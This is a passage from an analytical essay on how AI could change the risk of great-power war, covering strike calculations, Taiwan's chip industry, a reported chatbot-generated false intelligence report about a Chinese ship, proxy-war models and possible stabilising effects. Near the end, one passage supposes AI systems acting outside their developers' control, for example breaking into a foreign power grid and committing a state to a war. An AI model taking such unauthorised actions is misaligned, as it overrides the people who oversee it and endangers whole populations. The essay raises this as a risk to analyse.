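A simple calculation shows how much depends on these beliefs. Let q be the chance that the rival will gain a decisive lead if nobody stops it, L the share of all future value that the threatened state would then lose, and s the chance that a strike would prevent this. The strike might also start a major war, with probability r, and that war would destroy a share D of the state's future value. Leaving aside the direct costs of the strike, it is worthwhile only if:

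qsL > rD

The table uses invented numbers and assumes that the war would be nuclear and would destroy 90 per cent of future value.

| What leaders believe | q | s | L | Strike only if the chance of major war is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A decisive lead is likely and a strike would probably work | 80% | 70% | 50% | 31% |
| A decisive lead is unlikely | 20% | 70% | 50% | 8% |
| It is unlikely, and a strike would probably fail | 20% | 20% | 50% | 2% |
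| The same, but a lead would do limited harm | 20% | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |

The lower rows are probably closer to the truth, because leads in AI are hard to observe, which should keep q low. Satellite images can show a large data centre but not a better training method or how a company uses its chips. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in 2025 that this makes deterrence by sabotage unreliable, because a state could miss a real breakthrough or attack over an imaginary one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect spies to supply much of the missing information, since AI companies are poorly protected against them.

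A strike may also achieve little, because a developer can keep copies of a model in many places and its researchers would still know their methods. If the attacker's aim is to catch up, stealing the model would be cheaper and safer than bombing the developer's facilities. A lead of several months may end before its owner can do much with it, in which case waiting would be better than stealing or bombing.

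Even a long lead in AI may change the military balance slowly. Ding argues that general-purpose technologies take decades to spread, and this applies to military AI because armed forces have to buy equipment, train people and change their plans before better software helps them much. Cyberattacks are the main exception, because an attacker needs few new machines.

These objections are weaker if AI speeds up its own development enough to shorten every later step. Leaders may also act on their fears. Trump was boasting to reporters in September when he claimed a lead of "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", but if the Chinese government believed both that claim and the argument that a lead would be decisive, the situation would be closer to the table's first row. Fast power shifts therefore raise the estimated likelihood of war, slightly while leaders doubt that argument and much more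 if they come to believe it.

### Taiwan's chips

One company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips at its factories in Taiwan. By common estimates, Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, though TSMC has begun producing some in Arizona. American companies design most of the chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns.

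The nearest historical comparison is Japan in 1941, which attacked South-East Asia for its oil after the United States cut off supplies. The American chip controls resemble that embargo in one way, which is that they could lead China to expect further losses of trade. Copeland argues that a dependent state becomes dangerous when it expects to lose trade, and the controls on China have tightened for several years. The rule of November 2026 applies even to chips already in foreign data centres, if their owners begin renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

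Chips differ from oil in two ways that make war less attractive. First, chips keep working for years, whereas oil is used up, and China makes less advanced chips of its own. A shortage would therefore slow Chinese AI without forcing China to fight before its supplies ran out. Second, conquest would bring little reward. An invader can repair an oilfield, but TSMC's factories depend on foreign machines, software, chemicals and spare parts, and on engineers who might leave or refuse to work. A war would probably stop production even if the buildings survived.

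Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about 10 per cent of world output in its first year, with China losing about 17 per cent of its own output and the United States about 7 per cent. Chips would also not be the main reason for such a war, since China claimed the island long before Taiwan made advanced chips.

The controls weaken this restraint, though it is hard to say how far. If Chinese companies cannot buy the best chips from Taiwan, they lose less when the factories stop, while American AI companies lose most of their supply. A Chinese government that believed AI would decide the balance of power might then see some advantage in a war or blockade that halted production for everyone. This motive differs from Japan's because the aim would be to deny the chips to a rival, and acting on it would require leaders to accept huge losses for a relative gain.

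New factories in America would reduce the damage that a war over Taiwan would do to the United States. In the decoupling model of Mayer and colleagues, that reduction makes a settlement slightly less likely. The factories might also make the United States less willing to defend the island. China could see that as a chance to attack, though the war might then involve no other great power.

Other trade restrains the United States and China less than its volume suggests. The Board of Trade that Trump and Xi set up deals with "non-sensitive goods", which seems to exclude advanced chips, AI and Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. Farm goods and holiday decorations are easy to replace. American dependence on rare earths, which are hard to replace, helped bring about the trade truce of 2025. This is fair evidence that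 dependence can stop a trade war, but little evidence that it can stop a military one.

On balance, the chip trade probably lowers the risk of war today, because fighting would destroy what both sides want. That restraint on China will weaken as American controls or its own factories make it less dependent on Taiwan.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

In September 2026 CNN disclosed an incident from that spring, during the American war with Iran. An intelligence report had circulated across the American armed forces, warning that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

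Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* summarizes CNN's account of the military's preparations. Four sources said American forces moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the false report and found that an analyst at Special Operations Command had produced it with an AI chatbot.

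The analyst had asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, so it looked like any other. A source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

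That may overstate the danger. American intelligence made similar mistakes about China before chatbots existed. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran, and its navy followed the ship for weeks. Inspectors in Saudi Arabia found none. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because analysts had misidentified the building, and three Chinese journalists died. China protested both times, but neither incident led to fighting. Boarding a ship by mistake in 2026 would probably have ended the same way. However, two cases are a small sample, and China's navy is far stronger now.

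The incident is more worrying as a sign of how often such errors could occur. One of CNN's sources said the chatbot's mistake was not the only one in the intelligence agencies. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* adds that no single set of rules governs how American analysts use AI, and that some officials think AI pressures analysts to work faster. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* reports that more than 1.3 million American defence personnel have used the Pentagon's own AI service.

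Suppose that 1,000 reports a year could prompt a military operation, that 1 per cent of them are wrong, and that checks catch 99 per cent of the errors. One false report would then go undetected every ten years. If AI as accurate as human analysts tripled the number of reports, and hurried officials caught only 98 per cent of the errors, six would go undetected every ten years.

People can also be too quick to blame AI. In March 2026, after an American missile killed more than 150 people at an Iranian school, many critics suspected an AI targeting error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials and others familiar with the bombing campaign blamed human mistakes.

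In 1914 railways and telegraphs left governments days to decide, and in 1983 Stanislav Petrov had minutes. AI could shorten the time further if commanders let it choose targets or recommend a response, leaving less chance for the kind of second look that stopped the interception. Error and speed raise the estimate modestly. Most of the increase should be in small clashes, few of which become wars.

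### How smaller wars could draw in the great powers

The Chinese ship was in danger because the United States was already at war with a third country. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) sets out two models of how such wars, along with civil wars and proxy wars, could lead to fighting between great powers.

Model A follows a single conflict as it grows. The risk is the product of four factors:

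Risk = (rate of smaller wars) × (chance that great powers back opposite sides) × (chance that this creates pressure to escalate) × (1 − chance that they calm the crisis)

Model B covers the indirect effects. Smaller wars can damage trust, strain alliances and serve as testing grounds for new weapons, which makes later crises between great powers more likely or more dangerous:

Risk = (effect of smaller wars) × (usual rate of great-power crises) × (chance that a crisis becomes a war)

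A value of 1 for the first factor would mean that smaller wars make no difference.

Kempkey and colleagues judge only which way AI is likely to move each factor, and they warn that the total increase may be small. They do not put numbers into either model or estimate the risk of great-power war directly. Invented numbers can still show which factor in Model A matters most. Suppose that four smaller wars start each year, great powers back opposite sides in a quarter of them, a tenth of those create serious pressure to escalate, and governments calm 95 per cent of the resulting crises. The risk is then 4 × 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5 per cent a year. When governments calm most crises, a slight drop in their success rate raises the risk sharply. If they calmed only 90 per cent in this example, the risk would double to 1 per cent a year.

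AI could cause such a decline. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that autonomous weapons might hit a great power's forces by mistake, that fabricated videos and messages could confuse leaders in a crisis, and that events could move too fast for diplomacy. They name the South China Sea as the most acute current case, because a clash between Chinese and Philippine ships could bring in the United States under its defence treaty with the Philippines.

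The best objection is that the Cold War superpowers backed opposite sides in dozens of conflicts but never fought a war with each other. Kempkey and colleagues reply that the risk was high but governments managed it. They point out that American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. They also cite a study of 58 cases in which a great power had promised to defend an ally. In 41 per cent of them, the adversary escalated anyway. This evidence is indirect, since most false alarms had nothing to do with proxy wars.

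The Cold War record is also less reassuring than a count of zero great-power wars implies. Kempkey and colleagues treat the Korean War as a near-miss, but Levy lists it as a great-power war, and it began as a war between two Korean governments. If there were 40 proxy conflicts, then one in 40, or 2.5 per cent, became a great-power war. Even if none of the 40 had, the record would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 per cent.

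This makes the record number of conflicts in 2025 more important, because each one in which great powers back opposite sides is another chance for Model A to apply. Smaller wars therefore raise the estimate, although any historical rate that includes the First World War, which followed the Balkan Wars, already reflects part of this effect.

### How AI could make war less likely

Many wars begin because rivals misjudge each other's strength or willingness to fight. If AI gave both governments a clearer view of each other's troops, weapons and intentions, they would agree on terms more easily. In the earlier example based on Mayer and colleagues' bargaining model, cutting the leaders' uncertainty about each other by about a tenth would raise the share of disputes they settle from 77 to 93 per cent. The benefit depends on leaders trusting their AI systems' assessments and on neither side using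 AI to deceive the other. Very clear intelligence could also reveal where a rival's nuclear forces are hidden, which would make a first strike more tempting.

Verification could do more, because it addresses the commitment problem itself. Training the largest models takes many thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, and few factories make those chips, so inspectors could count them. AI might also inspect a rival's project and report only whether it broke the rules, without revealing its secrets. Nobody has yet shown that two hostile governments would trust such an inspector. Progress from better methods would also be harder to limit than progress from more chips.

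The two governments' first step is an AI dialogue meant to prevent misunderstandings, share ways of testing advanced models and set up a direct line for serious incidents, according to the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. In November Trump, Xi and President Putin also declared that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, according to *APEC Summit* (2026), a report by the Russian state news outlet Sputnik. American and Soviet leaders made a similar declaration in 1985, two years before their first treaty to eliminate a whole class of missiles. Such declarations are easy to make, but a working line between two militaries would have been useful if American forces had boarded the Chinese ship.

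A lasting imbalance of power might also bring peace, because if one state gained a lead that no rival could hope to overcome, the others would have little reason to start a war they were sure to lose. Milner and Solstad found fewer wars and disputes when power was more concentrated, and no great powers fought each other in the years after 1991, when the United States was far stronger than any other state. But rivals would have the best reason to attack before the lead became secure, and any peace that followed could be harsh for everyone except the leading state.

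Those who expect AI to reduce the risk of war are right that it could improve remedies for most of the usual causes. But the errors have already begun, and their case depends on governments adopting the remedies in time.

### Features without a good precedent

Three features of the present have no close match in the wars since 1495.

| Feature | Nearest precedent | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
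| Rivals with nuclear weapons compete over a technology that might defeat those weapons | Cold War work on missile defence and tracking submarines | Down, unless leaders come to doubt that their weapons would survive |
| Private companies lead the technology | Arms makers and chartered trading companies | Wider in both directions |
| AI systems may act outside their developers' control | Officers who acted without orders | Up by an unknown amount, and wider |

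Nuclear weapons lower the estimate even when power is shifting fast, because war would destroy so much. This holds only while both sides can retaliate. The United States worked on missile defence from the 1950s, and the Soviet Union feared it, but neither side came close to being able to stop a full attack. If AI made it possible to stop one, or made leaders think it soon would, the nuclear era would no longer be a good reference class.

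Governments ran the first nuclear weapons programmes and ordered every battleship. Today companies decide much of what AI to build and when to release it, so a rival government may be unable to tell a business decision from a national one. A government that promised to limit AI would also have to make its companies comply. But these companies have customers and investors in many countries and would lose heavily in a war, and their researchers change jobs and share ideas, which shortens leads. Most business leaders opposed war in 1914 but could not prevent it. There is no good basis for saying whether the companies' role makes war more or less likely overall.

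The third and least familiar feature is that an AI system acting on its own could commit a state to a conflict its leaders had not chosen, for example by breaking into a foreign power grid. Japanese officers acted without their government's approval when they seized Manchuria in 1931. The victim of an AI attack would have to decide quickly whether it was deliberate, and the attacker's denial would sound the same either way. Kempkey and colleagues add that a government at war might rush to deploy unreliable systems and give them more authority, but they consider the evidence too limited for even a rough model. A shared fear of losing control could also lead rivals to cooperate, which is part of the reason for the new incident channel.

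No past data show how large these effects are. Applying a multiplier between one half and two to Clare's mixture would change the ten-year chance of war from 9 per cent to between about 5 and 17 per cent. A wider range of multipliers would be just as defensible.
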